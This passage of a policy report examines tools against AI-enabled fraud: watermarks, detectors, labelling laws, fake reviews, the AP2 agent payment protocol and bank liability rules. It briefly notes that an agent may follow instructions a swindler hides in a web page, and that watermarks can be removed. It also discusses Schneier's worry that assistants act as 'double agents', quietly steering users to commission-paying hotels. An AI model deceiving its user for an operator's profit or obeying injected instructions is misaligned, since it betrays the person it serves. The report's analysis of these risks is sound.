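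Marking text is harder because a sentence has no spare detail in which to hide a mark. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next word at random from a list of likely ones. In a simplified version of SynthID's method, the model draws two candidates each time. A secret key, combined with the preceding words, gives each candidate a 0 or a 1, as if by tossing a coin. If only one gets a 1, the model uses that one. Often both draws are the same word, so the key has no effect on the choice.

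Suppose the two draws differ 40 per cent of the time. The chosen word then has a 1 with probability

0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6

compared with 0.5 in unmarked text. Somebody with the key can count the 1s. A marked message of 25 words should have about 15 of them, but an unmarked message reaches 15 about one time in five. A marked essay of 400 words should have about 240, which an unmarked essay reaches less than one time in 20,000. The real system runs many such contests for each word, which strengthens the signal, but long texts are still much easier to identify than short ones. A fraudulent text message is usually short.

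Rewording the text in another program weakens the watermark. A swindler can also avoid it by running a model that anyone may download. Adler and colleagues note that users of some such models can delete the watermarking code. Their more basic objection is that a thousand fake accounts can deceive readers about how many people agree by reposting what real people wrote, which leaves no AI-made text to mark.

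### AI-text detectors

Detectors that look for the style of AI writing need no cooperation from whoever made the text, but the early ones were poor. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught 26 per cent of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human ones. If 20 students in a year group of 200 had used AI, it would have caught about five of them and wrongly flagged about 16 of the other 180. OpenAI withdrew it within six months. That year, Stanford researchers tested seven detectors on English essays that non-native speakers had written for a language test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays.

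Later detectors are much better. In 2025 the University of Chicago economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that the best commercial one could limit false accusations to one human text in 200 and still catch nearly all the AI-written ones. At that rate, about one innocent student in the same year group would be accused. Like the banknote detectors of the 1850s, though, these programs have to be updated as new forgeries appear, and swindlers can test a message on them before sending it.

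A good AI detector helps a teacher who has forbidden AI, but someone who receives a message from a stranger wants to know whether it is a fraud, not whether AI wrote it.

### Labelling laws

The transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act took effect in August 2026, according to Buza and Vaithyanathan's *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (2026). Companies that offer generative AI must mark the audio, images, video and text it produces in a form that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. An amendment gave companies a few more months to start marking the output of systems already on the market. People must also be told that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, and anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose it.

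California's AI Transparency Act takes effect on 2 August 2026, after legislators delayed it from January. It applies to AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their makers must put a hidden mark in images, video and audio and offer the public a free tool for detecting it, with a penalty of 5,000 dollars per violation. The law does not cover text, so an AI-written email needs no mark.

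From January 2027, California will also require large online platforms to show users a file's provenance data and forbid them from knowingly removing it. This matters more than the marking requirement because most records are lost on the platforms. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must give buyers the option of adding a provenance record.

These laws mostly bind companies that were willing to mark their output anyway. They will make AI content easier to recognise when the people using it are honest, but swindlers with downloaded models will ignore them. A mark will therefore be good evidence that AI made something, but unmarked content may still come from AI.

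### When the check locks people out

Stricter identity checks also keep out honest people. Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, studied how blind and low-vision Americans prove who they are to government services. They analysed 219 Reddit posts and interviewed 16 people, although some tallies cover only 13.

One woman could not get into her Social Security account because every photograph she took of her identity card failed the website's check. By the time another participant had fetched a one-time code from her email, the page had restarted and sent a new one. Proving identity in person could be difficult too. A third participant, who could not read the screen at an office terminal, had to bring a friend and say her number in a waiting room, even though the check was supposed to protect it: "I have to say my social security out loud".

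Oommen and Sharma argue that checks that exclude people are also insecure, because people who need the service find riskier ways to get it. For example, they give their details to helpers or write down their passwords. Several participants found the telephone easiest, but voice cloning now threatens that option. In 2025 the Social Security Administration announced that it would stop verifying people by telephone for many services, then partly backed down after protests.

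Better design removes some of the problem. One participant could use Apple's face recognition by himself because it guides the user with sound and vibration. He found the face check from ID.me, a company that verifies people for government agencies, much less accessible. Another participant had once held documents up to a trained agent on a video call, which worked well but was rarely available. World's selfie check could be easy or hard to use, depending on how it guides someone who cannot see the screen.

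### Family code words

One participant in Oommen and Sharma's interviews knew older adults who had received fake emergency calls in an AI-copied voice, and a neighbour had lost 15,000 dollars. The participant's family then agreed on code words that a relative in real trouble could give over the phone.

A family code word is a return to personal trust, but relatives who once recognised each other by voice now also need something that a recording of the voice does not contain. A code word costs nothing, needs no camera and works for someone who cannot see. The family has to agree on it before an emergency and change it after anyone has used it where others could hear. They must also be willing to refuse a sobbing caller who claims to have forgotten it, or at least to ring the relative back on a known number first.

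A family secret does not help with strangers. A bank cannot share one with millions of customers, or at least not without the risk that thieves will steal it from its records.

### The four tests

The tools do very differently on the four tests for scaling:

| Tool | Does it cover most traffic? | Does the guarantor pay when wrong? | Is a new identity costly? | Can anyone check the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
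| World ID | Only inside firms that require it | It could lose the sites that accept it | Yes on one site, no on the next | Mostly only the issuer can look for duplicates |
| C2PA record | No, platforms often discard it | The signer can lose its certificate | Fairly, since signers need approval | Anyone can check the signature, but not the scene |
| Watermark | Only content from systems that add one | Fines for missing marks, none for missed frauds | No, a swindler can switch models | Only with the right key or tool |
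| AI-text detector | Yes, for longer texts | It may lose customers | No, it judges the text alone | Rarely, and a wrongly accused writer can seldom prove it |
| Family code word | Yes, within the family | The family bears the loss itself | Yes, an impostor has to learn the word | Yes, by ringing the relative back |

The code word works best because the people who rely on it also run it. World ID comes closest to this arrangement inside a single firm, where the employer can require badges, pays for any fraud that gets past them, and can call the real finance director to check.

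The weakest point of personhood credentials on the open internet is that they were not designed to show good character. William Thompson, who stole New Yorkers' watches in 1849, was a real and distinct person and would have qualified for one. If he had needed it to approach people, the first complaint could have stopped him from stealing again in that city. He could still have stolen the first watch, though, and under the privacy rules of the 2024 proposal the next city would not have known about the complaint.

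## Reputation, escrow and liability when AI does the communicating

Personhood credentials concern identity, while reviews, escrow and fraud liability rules concern conduct. In principle, the last three can work without anyone knowing whether a person or a machine sent the message. But AI can now write reviews almost for free.

### Reviews written by AI

Readers can no longer recognise a fake product review by its wording. For *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), Meng, Harvey and colleagues took 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen goods and had ChatGPT write 25 more. They told it to vary the length, use some slang and make about five mistakes in every ten reviews. When 300 adults in Britain tried to tell the two kinds apart, they were right 50.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

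Language models were no better than people at telling real reviews from fake ones, but they made different mistakes. People were suspicious of glowing reviews and easily fooled by fake complaints, while the models tended to accept most reviews as real. An AI agent that reads reviews before buying for its user may therefore be easier to fool than the user.

It is harder to measure how often anyone posts such reviews. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) uses an indirect method, drawing on 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses. Trustpilot marks a review as verified if it can link it to a real purchase or experience, and about 40 per cent were unverified. The paper compares verified and unverified reviews from the week before and the week after OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices. If people were using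 AI to write fake reviews, only the unverified ones should have changed.

The unverified reviews became slightly harsher. Relative to verified ones, their share of one-star ratings rose by 0.34 percentage points and their share of five-star ratings fell by 0.46. The change followed the release of new AI models rather than price cuts, and those releases also brought short bursts of reviews. Lerman and colleagues think firms were mostly using AI to attack competitors.

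That reading is plausible but far from certain. Trustpilot's filters may catch fake praise more often than fake complaints, and the data include only reviews that passed them. Customers with real grievances may also have started using AI to write their complaints. The researchers expected AI to make reviews more alike in wording but found no significant change. The one-star share was already about 26 points higher among unverified reviews, so the effect is tiny by comparison. The study suggests that better models changed what people posted, but it can't show how many reviews AI wrote.

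Review sites catch some fakes. Trustpilot reports removing about 6 per cent of reviews as fake, and its software finds most of those. According to figures repeated by Thrive Agency, a marketing firm, Yelp users contributed about 22 million reviews in 2025, and the site filtered out nearly 500,000 of them, roughly 2 per cent, because it suspected they were AI-written. Pangram's *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* gives a similar share for Amazon, though Pangram sells AI detectors.

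All these figures include only what a detector recognises. In *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026) trained a detector on AI-written reviews of businesses and Google services. It scored 99.98 per cent on similar reviews but did worse on Reddit posts, news articles and film reviews.

Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites have to rely on proof of purchase. If a person charges 5 dollars to write a fake review and AI does it for a cent, a thousand fake reviews cost 10 dollars instead of 5,000. If the site accepts reviews only from buyers, each fake review also requires a sale. On a 20-dollar item, a seller who secretly refunds the buyer still pays perhaps 3 dollars to the marketplace and 4 dollars in postage, so a thousand reviews cost at least 7,000 dollars even if the text is free. Attacking a competitor costs more, because the attacker has to buy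 the competitor's goods.

American law gives review sites little reason to keep out fake reviews. The federal ban on them does not apply to the companies that host them, because those companies are not legally liable for what outsiders post, according to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* A site that lets fakes through risks only its readers' confidence, which review sites so far seem to be keeping. In a January 2026 survey of more than 1,000 American consumers, commissioned by the marketing company Omnisend, 84 per cent said they trusted online product reviews, and a third said they trusted them more than they had two years earlier (Digital Commerce 360, 2026).

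### Will people return to names they know?

In *The key to regaining trust in the era of AI* (2026), Gautam Mukunda predicts that this confidence will not last. Buyers cannot crash-test every stroller themselves, so they must rely on other people's judgement. For a while they relied on crowds of strangers online, but AI can now invent such people. He cites a study of 65,000 English-language web articles in which the share written mainly by AI rose from about 5 per cent before ChatGPT to more than half by late 2024.

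Mukunda doubts that individual scepticism will help much, because repetition makes a claim feel true even to people who know it is false. He therefore expects people to turn back to established institutions, named authors and individuals with a track record. He says readers can be sure that he himself exists, for example, because somebody at Bloomberg, which published the column, has met him and would lose their job if he turned out to be a chatbot.

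In this report's terms, Bloomberg is a guarantor with something to lose, but Americans show little sign yet of returning to such guarantors for news. In 2025 Gallup found that 28 per cent had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully and fairly, the lowest figure it had recorded. The same year the Reuters Institute found that more Americans got news from social media and video sites (54 per cent) than from television (50 per cent). These figures don't refute Mukunda's forecast, but the recovery would start from a very low point.

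His commercial evidence is the product-testing site Wirecutter, which The New York Times bought for 30 million dollars in 2016. In the second quarter of 2025, the company's combined revenue from Wirecutter, licensing and other sources reached 70.5 million dollars. Wirecutter earns commissions from shops when readers buy what it recommends, so sellers pay for the advice, as websites paid for TRUSTe's seal. Wirecutter stays honest because readers notice when a stroller it recommended loses a wheel. People who read a false report about a distant war usually don't notice the error, and have to hope that a rival newspaper does.

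A return to trusted names would also make those names more attractive to forgers, just as a sound bank's notes were the most profitable to copy. In Singapore, scam cases fell overall in 2025, but cases of callers posing as government officials more than doubled, to over 3,000, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs (MHA, 2026). The average loss was more than 72,000 Singapore dollars. Mukunda's readers can check for his column on Bloomberg's own site, but someone who gets a call from "the police" has to hang up and call the police back to check.

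### How an AI agent shows it had permission

When an agent such as Dots or Muse buys something, the shop needs to know that the user allowed it, and the user needs some protection if the agent buys the wrong thing. Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose. In April 2026 it donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, and added support for purchases an agent makes while its user is away (Nawrocki, 2026). Mastercard contributed a companion system, and people from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that is turning both into a standard. The two card networks had already started their own agent programmes in 2025, which replace the customer's card number with a substitute tied to one agent.

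AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol* sets out the procedure. Suppose a woman wants two concert tickets that go on sale while she is asleep:

1. She tells her agent to buy two tickets for at most 90 dollars each. It drafts two signed permissions, called mandates, one for what it may buy and one for what it may pay.
2. She reads the limits on a screen that runs ordinary software, with no language model involved, and signs. The mandates name the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows.
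3. When sales open, the shop sends the agent a signed offer of two seats at 85 dollars each.
4. The agent signs final versions of both mandates, which a hash ties to that exact offer.
5. The shop checks the purchase against her limits, and the company that holds her card details checks the payment. Either can refuse.
6. If both agree, the payment goes through and the shop and the payment company issue signed receipts.

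The agent may not use the mandates for a second offer unless it has a signed rejection of the first, so it can't buy the tickets twice. Ordinary software does all the checking because AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker. A language model can misread an instruction, or follow one that a swindler has hidden in a web page.

If the woman finds that she paid 140 dollars a seat, the card network can compare the purchase with the mandate she signed, according to AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If the mandate had a 90-dollar limit, a company that should have refused the sale let it through. But AP2 supplies only the evidence. Its specification leaves settling disputes to others, so who pays will depend on the card networks' own rules.

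Another weakness of the mandates is that the agent drafts them. If it writes "two tickets, any date" and the buyer signs without reading closely, the record will accurately show that she agreed to the mistake. The mandates also don't show that the tickets are genuine, so a buyer still needs escrow like Alipay's or a refund guarantee like eBay's.

### What escrow can't cover

Escrow requires that the buyer, or someone judging a dispute, can tell at some point whether the seller delivered. It suits an AI agent's purchases well because you can check that a parcel contains the right jacket whether a person or an AI ordered it.

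Escrow is harder to use for advice, because buyers can seldom check its quality before the payment is released. Suppose an adviser charges 100 dollars for a share tip, and an escrow service releases the fee only if the share has risen after a month. Shares picked at random rise in roughly half of all months, so an adviser who knows nothing can have AI write a personal letter to each of 1,000 clients, recommend shares at random, and collect about 50,000 dollars. Holding the fee for ten years would be a fairer test, but no honest adviser could wait that long to be paid. Medical advice is also hard to judge by results, since patients often get well anyway, as Peruna's customers did.

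News usually involves no payment to hold in escrow, and the reader may never find out that a story was false. In a friendship there is nothing to deliver. The romance swindler sends messages every day for two months without asking for money, and the victim eventually sends it as a loan or an investment. An escrow service could in theory hold that money, but a victim who believes she is helping a man she loves will see no reason to use one.

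### A deposit from unknown senders

In *An Economic Answer to Unsolicited Communication* (2004), Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed a different use for held money, to reduce junk email. Under their scheme, an unknown sender posts a small deposit with each message. The recipient can keep it if the message wasted her time, and otherwise the sender gets it back. People she already knows pay nothing.

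The idea is that senders usually know better than any filter whether a message is worth reading. A filter can only block messages, while a deposit also gives a sender with something useful to say a way to get attention. The three showed that in some cases deposits would leave recipients better off than a free filter that never made a mistake.

A five-cent deposit on a million messages ties up 50,000 dollars. A dentist who sends 200 reminders to new patients ties up 10 dollars and probably gets nearly all of it back. The robocaller in the earlier example spent 5,000 dollars on a million calls and took in 50,000. If everyone he called kept the deposit, he would lose 5,000 dollars. If only 60 per cent did, the deposits would cost him 30,000 and he would still make 15,000. Five cents is a small reward for pressing a button, so the second case may be more realistic.

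Deposits work against swindlers who send huge numbers of messages and earn very little from each. They do almost nothing to stop AI-written romance fraud. The swindler in the earlier example made an average of 80 dollars per target and would become a known contact after the first reply. Thieves could also send messages from hijacked accounts and lose the owners' deposits instead of their own.

Like call signing, the scheme works well only once nearly everyone uses it, and no major email service requires a deposit. AI agents might make deposits less of a nuisance by posting and reclaiming them without involving their users. AP2 already supports digital currencies, partly to allow very small payments.

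### Making banks pay: the British rule

A rule about who bears the loss works the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Since 7 October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund many customers whom swindlers tricked into sending money. These are called authorised push payment (APP) scams because the customer orders the transfer. Customers lost £460 million to them in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned.

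The customer's bank normally has to refund the money within five business days, and the bank that received the payment owes half of the refund. The rule caps refunds at 85,000 pounds per claim. A bank may keep back up to 100 pounds and may refuse customers who did not take enough care, for instance because they ignored a specific warning. It can do neither if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the fraud harder to resist.

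The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, so it would not cover a firm the size of Arup. It also excludes payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a person's own accounts.

The biggest change was making the receiving bank pay a share. A swindler needs an account to receive the stolen money, and the bank that provided it had generally lost nothing. Suppose one new account in 1,000 goes on to receive 10,000 pounds from fraud victims. The bank now owes 5,000 pounds on that account, or 5 pounds for every account it opens. An extra check that costs 2 pounds per customer is worth making if it stops at least 40 per cent of such accounts.

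In the rule's first 18 months, banks refunded 316 million pounds, or 88 per cent of the money lost in qualifying claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Frontier Economics put the share at 65 per cent when it included frauds the rule doesn't cover, up from 54 per cent before the rule. That share ranged from 21 to 94 per cent between firms, partly because they recorded cases differently.

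Frontier Economics also found that losses fell by about 21 per cent from their 2023 level, or 73 million pounds a year. Firms that previously had the most fraud improved the most. Before the rule, many large banks followed a voluntary code on refunds, and in 2023 its members repaid 68 per cent of losses, compared with 17 per cent at most other firms. One firm outside the code called the new rule "the main driver behind the investment" it made in fraud controls, and its losses were about half what it had forecast.

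The regulator had also begun to publish each large bank's fraud record in October 2023. Banks used the figures to compare themselves but seldom gave them as a reason for spending money, and Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that customers left the worst performers. Having to pay changed the banks' behaviour far more than publication did.

The evidence has weaknesses. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there is no comparison group. UK Finance, which represents the banks, objects that the evaluation misses slow frauds because it counted only losses that victims reported within six months. Victims of romance fraud make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise they are being defrauded. Some swindlers also seem to have moved to payments that the rule does not cover, such as transfers abroad, where losses rose by 39 million pounds between 2023 and 2025.

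Firms spent an extra 44 to 56 million pounds a year on prevention and handling claims, which leaves a net benefit of 17 to 29 million. If the rule caused all of the rise in fraud abroad, and slow frauds fell as much as quick ones, the net result is between a loss of 4 million and a gain of 8 million. Frontier Economics thinks that fraud would otherwise have grown, partly because of AI, which would make the true benefit larger. The rule fairly clearly made banks try harder, but it is much less clear how far total fraud has fallen.

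Critics of refunds worry that protected customers will stop being careful, and EachNet's buyer protection did make cheating worse. So far British banks have rejected only 3 per cent of claims for lack of care, and that share has not risen. But only 24 per cent of consumers knew about the refund rule, and people can't become careless because of a guarantee they have never heard of.

### Singapore's narrower scheme

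Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on 16 December 2024, according to the law firm Reed Smith. *Understanding the Proposed Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF)*, from the media and telecoms regulator IMDA, explains that the scheme assigns losses according to who broke a duty. The bank pays if it broke one of its duties, such as notifying the customer of outgoing payments. If the bank met all its duties but the telephone company broke one of its own, such as filtering scam text messages, the telephone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer gets nothing under the scheme.

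Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework covers only phishing, in which a scammer uses a fake website to get a customer's login details and then empties the account. *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (MAS, the central bank, 2026) reports that victims made the payments themselves in 79 per cent of scam cases in the first half of 2025. *Banks cannot fight modern scams with fragmented data* (Chris Banks, 2026) gives a figure of more than 80 per cent for the first half of 2026. AI imitations of friends and officials mostly lead to payments of this kind, so the framework does not cover the frauds that AI helps most.

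*Fraud, scam claims against S’pore financial firms rise for third year* (Chor, 2026) describes a 74-year-old woman who sent swindlers about 1.2 million Singapore dollars over two weeks. They had posed as bank and government officials and told her that she was under investigation for money laundering. When her bank asked about the transfers, she repeated the swindlers' cover story that she was buying a property. The bank maintained that she had authorised the payments and offered 10 per cent as goodwill, which she accepted. Fraud claims at the disputes centre that handled her case rose 18 per cent in the year to June 2026, to 1,515.

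The British rule might not have done much better for her. Its cap of 85,000 pounds is worth roughly 150,000 Singapore dollars, and a bank could have argued that she showed too little care by misleading its staff. The cap is high enough to cover more than 99 per cent of British claims in full, but not the largest losses.

Singapore requires more of other companies than Britain does. British critics complain that their country's rule puts the cost on banks and none on the social networks and telephone companies through which much of the fraud arrives. Singapore makes telephone companies share the liability, and since September 2025 its government has ordered Meta to remove advertisements and accounts that impersonate officials. It also requires banks to block payments or hold them for at least 24 hours when an account is emptying fast. This gives customers time to reconsider, but it also delays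 some genuine payments, such as those for a house.

### Friends and services

These liability rules deal with swindlers who use AI to impersonate somebody. The security expert Bruce Schneier is more worried about AI systems that people have chosen to use. His argument in *AI and Trust* (2023) begins with two kinds of trust that closely match personal and institutional trust.

Schneier thinks people confuse trust in friends with trust in services, and that companies encourage this with mascots and chatty social media accounts. He expects AI to make the confusion worse, because an assistant talks like a person and will know its user intimately. People will treat it as a friend when it is a company's for-profit service. He calls such services double agents. If an assistant recommends a hotel, the user can't tell whether it is the best choice or whether the hotel paid a commission.

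Schneier thinks competition will not solve this because exploiting users is too profitable. He wants governments to regulate the companies that build and run AI, since there is always a person behind what the system does. Operators would have to disclose how they train their systems and what biases the systems have. They would also owe users a fiduciary duty, as doctors and lawyers do. Universities, non-profits or governments would build public models as an alternative.

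Mukunda's column can serve as a reply, though he did not write it as one. He argues that institutions that invest in credibility now will win customers later. A good deal of history supports him. Montgomery Ward's payment terms protected farmers with little help from the law, and packaged brands made many manufacturers careful. If one company's AI assistant gave plainly worse advice, users could switch to another's.

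But reputation protects users only if they notice when they have been badly served. Suppose an assistant books a room at 140 dollars when an equally good one nearby costs 125, and its operator collects 10 dollars from the hotel. The room is clean and the user is satisfied. She never sees the cheaper room, so p in the condition for honest dealing is close to zero, as it was for patent medicines, and the operator's reputation does not protect her. Under AP2, there would even be a record that she had approved the price.

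Schneier therefore seems right about hidden commissions and too sweeping about markets in general. The British experience suggests a similar split. The voluntary code got its members to refund most of what their customers lost, but receiving banks generally paid nothing until the law required it, and publishing their records did not have the same effect.

A fiduciary duty would be hard for users to enforce, because they can't complain about a breach they can't see, just as Wirecutter's readers can't tell when war reporting is wrong. Somebody else would have to check. A regulator could do this much as the Better Business Bureaus did with their paid shoppers, by sending an assistant the same hotel request a thousand times to see how often it picks the hotel that pays a commission.
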